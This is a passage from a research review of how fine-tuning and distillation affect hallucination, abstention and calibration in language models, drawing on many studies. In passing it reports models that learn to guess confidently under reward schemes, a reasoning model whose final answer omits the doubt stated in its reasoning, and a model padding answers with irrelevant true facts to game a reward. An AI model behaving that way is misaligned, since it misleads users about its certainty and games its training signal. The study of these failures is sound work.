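The researchers then trained three models on trivia questions with free-text answers. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For the second, the researchers replaced the answer to each unfamiliar question with "I don't know", and as the test questions became less familiar, it abstained more often instead. The third, a control, was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but the researchers placed them without regard to which questions were familiar. It learned to abstain, but did so about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

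This control matters a lot for distillation because a teacher's "I don't know" reflects what the teacher doesn't know, rather than what the student doesn't know. Suppose the teacher can't answer 5 of 100 questions and the student can't answer 60, including those 5. The student then sees confident answers to 55 of the 60 questions it can't answer. If it can't tell these questions apart, it best matches the teacher by answering confidently about 92% of the time.

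The fallback can also be worse than the formula implies. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. Early on, the models were guessing blindly. They predicted birthplaces and employers as well as an ideal model that uses only how common each one is, with no information about individuals. Once they began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who weren't in the training data. They were still less confident about these people than about those they had learned, so their probabilities partly reflected the difference.

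Reinforcement learning, like imitation, can produce blind guesses. Kang and colleagues also trained models with a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On a four-choice question, a random guess is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when it scored 0. Most benchmarks create a milder incentive to guess, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

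The same fallback can affect a reward model. To train models to write more accurate biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues needed reward models to estimate how many of a text's claims were true. They built two from Llama 2 7B, training one on texts by GPT-3.5 and the other on texts by Llama 2 7B itself. GPT-3.5 presumably got many facts right that Llama hadn't learned, so the first reward model was trained on high scores for claims it couldn't check, and it learned to overrate unfamiliar claims in general. In the second model's training data, unfamiliar claims mostly had low scores.

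| Training of the writer | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge trained on Llama's own texts | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model in the last row wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. Part of the latter model's advantage may come from the second judge, which had also trained on texts like the ones it had to score.

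### How much harm do unknown facts do?

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested what Google's PaLM 2-S base model knew, using a large set of short factual questions. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer, produced by taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers drawn at random from its probabilities. They then sorted the questions into four categories based on the 170 answers to each.

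| Category | Definition | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The top answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The top answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The top answer is never right, but a random one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
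| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

The Unknown label seems to be accurate. None of the models fine-tuned on a single category or on the natural mixture of all four got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. Models trained on more Unknown examples were less accurate on new questions, however long they were trained. This could have been because they had fewer useful examples to learn from, so the researchers also removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. When they stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data (epochs), removing the examples made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, when the models had fitted every example, those trained with the Unknown examples were clearly less accurate than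 those trained without them.

The delay has a simple cause, which is that the model fits Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones (the other three categories together). At the best stopping point it had fitted most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown. A linear regression over all the runs and epochs describes the relationship:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

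The two *N*s are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has fitted so far, and |*D*| is the size of the training set. The equation explains 86% of the variance. For a set that is half Unknown, it implies that a model that has fitted all the Known examples will lose about 4.2 points if it also fits the Unknown ones. The measured drop was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. On seven kinds of question that didn't appear in training, the coefficients were smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0, but had the same signs, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

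Training on one category at a time gives the starkest result.

| Fine-tuning examples | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, best stopping point | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
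| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

In the extreme case of training only on Unknown examples, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. With the natural mixture, more than a third of which is Unknown, it fell by less than two points. Models trained on MaybeKnown examples did better than those trained on the facts the base model was surest of, because they learned to retrieve facts that the base model recalled only some of the time.

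Three remedies worked in this setting. The first was to stop training early, which avoided most of the harm, although the best stopping point may differ between tasks when a developer trains on many at once. The second was to filter out the Unknown examples, which made long training nearly harmless. Later methods, such as the one in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), refine this by weighting examples according to how well the model knows them. The third was to keep the Unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know".

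| Training set, half of it Unknown | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Right, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, best stopping point | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| True answers, 50 epochs | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" for Unknown, best stopping point | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" for Unknown, 50 epochs | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

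The last two columns follow from the first two. Relabelling cut wrong answers by more than 60% at both stopping points. It also reduced right answers by four to seven points, so the model sometimes abstained on questions it would otherwise have got right.

All the training answers in this study were true facts from Wikidata, a public database, and none came from a teacher model. A teacher's answers would contain its own mistakes and would usually be long texts that mix familiar and unfamiliar claims, which are much harder to sort into categories. The study also covers only one model, because labelling the data took more than 15 million queries.

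These results are also hard to read as evidence of guessing. Apart from the relabelled versions, every model answered every question, so none could have started to guess more often. Accuracy can, however, show the loss of right answers. The model trained only on Unknown examples fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on facts that the base model had produced with every prompt. A model that guessed only when a question was unfamiliar should still have answered these correctly.

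### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) have since proposed, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, that these models forget facts they knew before fine-tuning. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Accuracy also fell by 11 to 12 points in two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

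Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible causes. They reasoned that if fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering without knowledge, any unknown facts should do similar harm. If the model runs out of capacity to store facts, the harm should depend on the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations, the harm should depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old.

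The researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds completely. Learning a million facts about name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas a million about random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. At 10,000 facts, the drop grew as the names became more like real ones, from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 3.8 for names with two random pieces, 7.2 for names with one, and 10.3 for fully name-like places.

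A simple model of memory explains why resemblance would matter. Each subject *x* has an internal representation *k*ₓ, its key, and each answer *y* has a direction *u*ᵧ. One training step on a new subject *j* with answer *a* changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *m* by

$$\delta_y(m) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u \rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_m \rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece as well, because the keys are similar. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece barely affects Milan.

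To fix this, the researchers propose a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is an earlier copy of the student and sees no hints. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy. They then continue training on everything, with an extra loss term (a forward KL divergence) that keeps the model's output probabilities close to the frozen copy's.

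| Training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and Unknown, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, with low-rank adaptation (training small added matrices) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| The same, updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation cuts the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learns nearly all the new facts. Someone who only wants to teach a format can update just the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. The model then learns hardly any new facts and forgets few old ones.

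Kaplan and colleagues also tested self-distillation on real imitation data, 15,000 Alpaca examples with answers written by a stronger model. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% over three epochs, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. With self-distillation, it ended at 85.2%, and a model judge rated the answers about as highly as those from ordinary fine-tuning. The test had only 229 questions, so ordinary fine-tuning ended six questions below its starting point, and stopping after the third epoch would have avoided the loss.

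### Telling a learned guess from a lost fact

The two explanations make different predictions, mostly about different questions.

| What to look at | If the model learned to guess | If the model forgot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it could answer before | Still right | Often wrong now |
| Questions it could never answer | More assertions, fewer abstentions | No particular change |
| Content of the wrong answers | Follows the answers to unfamiliar training questions | Drifts towards the answers for similar-looking new subjects |
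| Brief further training on other facts | Can restore the old behaviour | Can't bring back facts it doesn't contain |

On the first row, the evidence favours forgetting, or at least something beyond a learned guess. Kaplan and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues both found that their models lost many facts they had reliably known. On the third row, the drift towards B and C in Kang and colleagues' experiment is what we would expect from a learned guess, and forgetting doesn't explain it. Results from relabelling can't distinguish the two explanations, because a model that learns to write "I don't know" isn't being taught to guess or being taught the new facts.

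The case against guessing as the explanation is weaker than Kaplan and colleagues suggest. Their test leaves out every question the model couldn't answer beforehand, and those are the questions where a habit of guessing would show up. Their random identifiers also look nothing like place names, so a model could learn to guess about strings that begin with "Loc_" and still answer normally about Milan. If so, a learned habit of guessing would also do more harm the more closely the new names resembled real ones.

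Some of the "forgotten" facts can also be recovered. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught a 1.5B Qwen model the birth years, universities and other details of invented people, and then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the training questions of one type, such as those about university subjects, concerned people the model had not been taught about, its accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even for people it knew. The harm was smaller when the questions of a type covered both known and unknown people. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it produced the answer. If the name never helps during training, the model learns to answer from the wording of the question, which leads to something close to guessing even about people it knows.

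Training on known facts at the end repaired most of the damage. When these facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy also recovered on types of question that the added facts didn't cover, so the model must still have contained the answers. The harm also depended more on a task's wording than on its meaning. After training on one reasoning task with unknown facts, accuracy dropped by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording and by about 6 on differently worded ones, whether or not the tasks had the same meaning. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites similar findings that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how a model responds, not a loss of capability.

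Zucchet and colleagues reached a different conclusion. When they fine-tuned their small models on new people, accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, but the attention patterns hardly changed. They also reproduced the collapse in a toy network without attention, which suggests the damage was in the feed-forward layers, where models appear to store much of their factual knowledge. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly helped. Their models had 44 million parameters and were trained only on biographies, so the facts they had learned may have been easier to overwrite.

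Some evidence also suggests that a fine-tuned model still registers when it doesn't know an answer. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on trivia-style questions, after which it invented answers to unanswerable questions more often. A simple classifier, trained on the original model's internal activations to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, still worked well on the fine-tuned model, so the signal was intact even though the model had stopped acting on it. However, the test questions had false premises, so nobody could have answered them, and recognising a false premise isn't the same as recognising one's own ignorance.

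Shi and colleagues add that honesty came back after only 60 steps of retraining, but their own figures give reason to doubt this. On the same test, honesty training raised the model's score for spotting unanswerable questions from 56.5 to 68.6, but the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. The model seems to have learned mainly to refuse more questions of both kinds, much like Kang and colleagues' control.

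How often the student sees each fact probably matters most in distillation. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the harm to known facts appeared only after the model had gone through the data many times, and on Alpaca it appeared after the third epoch. A student trained on each of its teacher's answers only once or twice may forget little. But learning to guess blindly takes much less training, because the student only has to learn what kind of answer unfamiliar questions usually get, not any individual fact.

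## Do students trained on a larger model's outputs hallucinate more?

Small students often hallucinate more when trained on a larger model's outputs. In the most direct test, a 7-billion-parameter model gave on average more than twice as many wrong answers when its training data reflected a larger model's knowledge instead of its own. It also gave more right answers, because it abstained less. Among distilled reasoning models, an 8-billion-parameter student lost a lot of factual accuracy, while much larger students changed little on ordinary trivia. The results for reasoning models depend heavily on which model the student is compared with, and most of them don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

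### A small LLaMA learns from a larger one

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested Schulman's prediction with LLaMA 7B as the student and LLaMA 13B as the larger model. They had both models answer questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and built a training set from each model's results. They paired each question the model got right with the correct answer, and each one it got wrong with "I don't know". One training set therefore reflected which questions LLaMA 7B could answer, and the other reflected which ones LLaMA 13B could. They fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA 7B on each set and tested both copies on 17,524 new questions. The table shows the results after five epochs.

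| Training set reflects the knowledge of | Wrong | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong answers as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 426 | 6,614 | 10,484 | 6.1% |
| LLaMA 13B | 1,134 | 7,475 | 8,915 | 13.2% |
| Difference | +708 | +861 | −1,569 | |

The student of LLaMA 13B attempted 1,569 more questions than the other student. It had 708 more wrong answers and 861 more right ones, so 45% of the extra attempts were wrong. The two students are equally useful if a wrong answer does about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If it does more harm than that, the student of LLaMA 13B is the worse model. That student would do better in a pub quiz, where wrong answers aren't penalized, but for medical questions most people would prefer the one that abstained more often.

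The extra right answers also show that LLaMA 7B knew more than its own training set indicated. Each label was based on a single attempt, so a fact that the model recalls only some of the time could easily be labeled "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues found that such facts are especially useful to train on, and the 13B set probably contained more of them with their real answers.

It is less clear that the mismatch caused the extra errors. The 13B set contained fewer abstentions because LLaMA 13B got more questions right, and a student trained on fewer abstentions will answer more often, regardless of which questions they are attached to. Separating the two effects would have required a third student, trained on a set with as few abstentions as the 13B set, all of them on the questions LLaMA 7B was least able to answer.

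The 45% figure also varies widely by epoch. The share of extra attempts that were wrong was 29% after the first epoch, 85% after the third, and 50% over all five. The number of wrong answers was higher every time, by between 44% and 234%. But this is one pair of models on one dataset, and the larger model was less than twice the size of the smaller. Wee and Baghdadi also kept LLaMA 13B's own mistakes out of the data. A frontier teacher knows far more that a small student doesn't, and its answers usually aren't checked, so ordinary imitation could well do more harm than this.

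### Reasoning students on factual questions

By 2025, many students were learning from long chains of reasoning instead of short answers. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions that its makers collected to be difficult for GPT-4. They grouped the reasoning models by whether they were trained with fine-tuning alone (usually on a stronger model's reasoning), reinforcement learning alone, or both. Each pair of numbers below gives the comparison model's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

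| Reasoning model | Training, as the paper classifies it | Comparison model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | Base | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuning only | Base | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning only | Base | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Fine-tuning only | Base | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
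| Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning only | Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | Both | Chat | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both | Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both | Chat | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that distillation alone makes a model hallucinate more, while fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning makes it hallucinate less. The fall from 63.2% to 47.2% in the smallest student is large, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

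The baselines differ between the groups. The distilled students are compared with base models, which saw three worked examples before each question. Most of the models with both kinds of training are compared with versions their developers had already tuned for chat. That tuning may have made the chat versions less accurate, which would make the reasoning models look better by comparison. One exception, GLM-4-Z1-32B, improved on its own base model, so the baselines probably don't explain the whole difference.

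One student, Qwen3-14B, is also in the wrong group. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Qwen made it and the smaller Qwen3 models by fine-tuning followed by on-policy distillation from the largest Qwen3 models. Qwen3-14B's mixed result, slightly better on TriviaQA and worse on SimpleQA, therefore doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

A bigger problem for the question of honesty is that the paper reports only accuracy. The grader could mark an answer as "not attempted", but the results don't include how often it did. A student whose accuracy is 16 points lower may have made more false statements, abstained more, or failed to finish its reasoning. Accuracy alone can be misleading. Of Wee and Baghdadi's students, the student of LLaMA 13B was more accurate, at 42.7% against 37.7%, but it also gave far more wrong answers.

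Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost facts, either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of the smallest student in the table, on medical exam questions that no teacher model had written. Its TriviaQA score fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, a larger drop than the R1 student's. They then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but got wrong afterward. In 77% of these cases the problem was the answer's format or wordiness, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of them. Their scoring required an exact match. Yao and colleagues used a language model as the grader, which can accept different wording, so format should explain less of their drop, though it could still explain some.

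### The comparison with chat models

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared R1's students with instruction-tuned models of the same size, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 26.4 | 8.8 | 36.7 | 6.9 |
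| HaluEval-QA (choosing between two answers) | 36.7 | 14.6 | 38.4 | 11.6 |
| HalluQA (questions in Chinese) | 12.2 | 4.6 | 32.0 | 3.1 |

The middle row gives a reason to doubt that these losses are as large as they look. HaluEval-QA requires a model to choose which of two candidate answers is correct, so random guessing would score about 50%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score of 11.6%. The prompt required the answer inside special tags, so many of the outputs probably contained no readable choice. The chat models also scored below 50%, so they may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. The 7B pair is also harder to compare because DeepSeek built its 7B student on a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which may have had less factual knowledge to begin with.

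The results agree with those of Yao and colleagues on the direction of the change for 8B students. They add little about its size.

### How the reasoning goes wrong

Yao and colleagues looked for two kinds of failure in the reasoning behind wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model keeps trying in different words but follows the same faulty reasoning, sometimes until it runs out of space. In think-answer mismatch, the model gives a different answer from the one its reasoning reached.

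In the paper's example of a mismatch, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B tries to work out who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz group. In its reasoning, it settles on Freddie Keppard but says it is "not entirely confident". Its final answer names Fred Hager instead. The paper treats Keppard as the right answer, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton, so both names were guesses. Dropping the remark about confidence probably matters more for honesty than changing the name, because someone who reads only the final answer sees a plain statement of fact and none of the doubt in the reasoning.

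Most of the wrong answers, including more than 80% of those from a 7B student of R1, showed neither flaw repetition nor a mismatch. A model judge found flaw repetition in 9.7% of the student's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 17.9% on TriviaQA, compared with less than 6% on both for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Mismatches occurred in less than 2% of either model's wrong answers. The difference in flaw repetition may have as much to do with size as with training, since GLM-4-Z1-32B is more than four times as large as the student.

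In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) found something similar to flaw repetition much more often when they closely read 40 wrong answers by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to questions about medical codes. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, tends to work down the coding system level by level, from the chapter to the category to the exact procedure. The student often stopped near the top or skipped the steps. In 80% of the wrong answers, it used words like "wait" but never really gave up its first guess. In the other 20%, it moved between several answers and chose a wrong one. This fits earlier evidence that a student can pick up the phrases of careful reasoning without the skill. But the researchers read only wrong answers, so we don't know how often the same habit comes before a right one.

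Zhan and colleagues also report overconfident hallucination and a collapse of self-correction in students that fail. They studied these failures using teachers they had deliberately made hard to learn from, so the failures may be more extreme than those of ordinary students.

### Does the student lose its internal sense of doubt?

Yao and colleagues measured a model's confidence by putting each question to it ten times and counting how many answers agreed, rather than asking it to state its confidence. Expected calibration error rose from 0.112 to 0.127 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B was also slightly more accurate than its base model on the same benchmark, so a student's calibration can get worse even when its accuracy improves slightly.

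They then trained a probe, a classifier like the one Shi and colleagues used, to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be right. They report that the probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 47.2% for the R1 student, and conclude that distillation had destroyed some of the model's internal information about its own reliability.

The evidence for this conclusion is not usable. Those two numbers, like nearly all the others in the table of probe results, are exactly the models' TriviaQA accuracies. The table lists a probe accuracy of 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, but that model got 84.5% of the questions wrong, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have scored about 84.5%. The table most likely contains the wrong figures.

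*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Researchers trained Qwen3-14B to state the confidence that a probe had read from its activations. Before this training, when the model rated several answers of which only one could be true, its confidences added up to more than 200% on a third of the questions. Afterward, this happened on 13.3% of them. The distilled model's activations must have contained useful information about its reliability that its original stated confidence reflected poorly.

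### Results that point the other way

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues also compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B on multiple-choice questions about medical codes. The model gave only an answer, added an explanation, or first recalled the structure of the coding system as instructed.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Answer only | With explanation | With guided recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 33.2% | 40.4% |
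| R1-distilled | 37.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.9% | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 51.3% | 50.5% |

Distillation appears to clearly improve factual recall when the student is compared with the base model, but to reduce it by up to 9.5 points when the student is compared with the instruction-tuned model. The base model probably had trouble with the task format, since it received no worked examples and its 22.1% is about what guessing among four options would give. When Yao and colleagues gave their base models three examples, the same R1 student scored slightly below its base model. Much of the disagreement over whether distillation harms factual recall may come from differences in how many examples the base model receives.

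Long reasoning can also help newer distilled students recall facts. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, Qwen3-8B scored 20.5% without reasoning and 23.7% with it. On the medical codes, its score rose from 33.8% to 40.0%. Both ways of answering come from the same distillation, so we can't tell from these scores how distillation affected the model's knowledge.

The same holds for larger models. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-32B and two Gemini models, which keeps the stored knowledge constant, and found that reasoning helped the models recall more facts. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. So reasoning itself is unlikely to be what harms R1's students. The kind of reasoning they learned is a more likely cause.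 In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, but brought no benefit in mathematics. These gains are small, but they suggest that reasoning models already reason about as well as they can in mathematics and less well when recalling facts. A student that learns mainly from worked mathematics may well end up with the same weakness.

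### False claims on the way to a right answer

Developers usually select a teacher's solutions by checking only the final answer, so the reasoning may still contain false claims, including some that the teacher withdraws a sentence later. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies what happens to such claims in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own reasoning and the reward depends only on the final answer.

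They took false claims from reasoning that had led to a right answer and turned each into a multiple-choice question. If the model had written that Mount Everest is in Arizona, for instance, the question would ask where Everest is and offer Arizona among other wrong places. They then measured how much more often the model chose its own false claim after the training step that rewarded it:

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \; - \; a(M_p, h)$$

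Here *h* is the false claim, *M*ₚ is the model just before that training step, the *M*ⱼ are later versions up to the end of training at *T*, and *a* is 1 if the model chooses the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

Across six Qwen3 and Olmo models and two datasets, the average score was 4.83 percentage points. It was 0.17 points for false claims about questions outside the training set, which received no reward. Withdrawing a claim made almost no difference, since the models memorised retracted claims as strongly as the others. When "None of the above" was an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward than before. The effect was strongest on hard questions, where right answers are rare, so the training step that rewards one is larger.

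A five-point increase on a multiple-choice question is modest, and a model that picks a false claim from a list won't necessarily write it unprompted. But such claims were common, appearing in between a quarter and a half of the sentences in the models' reasoning.

Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test teacher-written reasoning. In principle it should carry a similar risk, because training a student to imitate the teacher's text makes every token more probable, including those in claims the teacher later rejects. A stronger teacher will presumably make fewer false claims. The student may also memorise them less easily than its own false claims, which must already have been probable enough for it to generate. The risk from teacher-written reasoning could be smaller or larger than the one Atmakuru and Goyal measured.

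### Size, subject and later training

On TriviaQA, the harm to R1's students shrinks as they get larger. The 8B student lost 16 points, the 14B student lost almost 6, the 32B student lost 1, and the 70B student gained 1. A plausible reason is that a larger base model can already answer most ordinary trivia questions, so it guesses less often. However, there is only one student of each size, and the 8B and 70B students are Llama models while the 14B and 32B students are Qwen models.

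Size gives less protection on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the largest student's score fell the most, from 21.9% to 16.9%. The smaller models could answer hardly any of these questions to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

The length of the answer matters too. DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 in Yao and colleagues' tests, which ask for one short fact at a time. But *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) found that R1's hallucination rate was 10 points higher than V3's on six sets of questions that call for long answers. That makes R1 a riskier teacher for essays and explanations than its short-answer scores suggest, because its students also learn from its long answers.

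Later training can reduce hallucination a good deal, depending on what it rewards. Reinforcement learning can also do great damage, as it did with MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, whose TriviaQA score fell from 45.4% to 15.5%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues instead rewarded the share of true claims in long answers. A model can raise that share by making fewer claims, so they also rewarded the number of true claims. A model can raise that number by adding true but irrelevant claims. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version said he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. They therefore rewarded relevance too. The final version's hallucination rate was 23.1 points lower than before, and its answers contained 23% more true facts.

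Li and Ng rewarded each step of the reasoning according to whether the evidence supported it. After this training, the Qwen2.5 7B base model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, although some of the gain may again come from learning the answer format. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), students also hallucinated less when they trained on several of the teacher's answers to each question instead of one.

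Neither of the reinforcement learning studies started from a student that had just been trained to imitate a teacher. The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, who worked with Qwen3-8B, a distilled model. They collected questions about well-documented facts that the model got wrong every time, then trained it on unrelated questions about rare facts. Fine-tuning on the right answers recovered 1% of the well-documented facts, and reinforcement learning recovered 10%. Repeatedly collecting the model's own correct attempts and training it on those recovered 9.6%, so most of the gain didn't require a penalty for wrong answers.

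## What happens to the teacher's uncertainty when its answers become training data?

When a developer collects only one answer per question, the data don't directly show how likely the teacher was to answer each question differently. A student can sometimes recover this uncertainty from many similar questions, and several methods pass it on more directly by using probabilities. Most of the clear successes are in classification, where the model picks from a fixed list of labels. In free text, the gains are smaller, and researchers have seldom measured calibration.

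### A 70/30 teacher and one sampled answer

Suppose a teacher answers a question with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. The entropy of this distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

For example, a teacher might have a 70% chance of answering A to a question and a 30% chance of answering something else. The developer asks once, and the teacher answers A. The imitation loss on this answer is lowest when the student gives A a probability of 100%, so nothing in the training example preserves the 30% chance of a different answer.

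Suppose the teacher gives answer A a 70% probability and answer B 30% on each of 1,000 questions. With one sampled answer per question, the training data contain about 700 As and 300 Bs. If the student can't tell the questions apart, it has to give them all the same probabilities, and its average loss is lowest when it gives A about 70%. It therefore learns the teacher's split, even though no single example shows it. But a student that can tell the questions apart, and trains long enough to memorise every answer, lowers its loss further by becoming certain of A on about 700 questions and of B on the rest.

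The developer may also have the teacher write its most probable answer each time. A is then the answer in all 1,000 examples, and the student becomes certain of A without memorising anything. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar but milder effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher writes A 84% of the time.

The table assumes that A is the true answer to 700 of the questions, so the teacher's 70% is calibrated. It also assumes that the student gives its most probable answer.

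| Answers in the data | What the student learns | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per question | One split for all questions | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| One sample per question | Each answer by heart | 100% | 58% | 42 points |
| The teacher's top answer | A for every question | 100% | 70% | 30 points |

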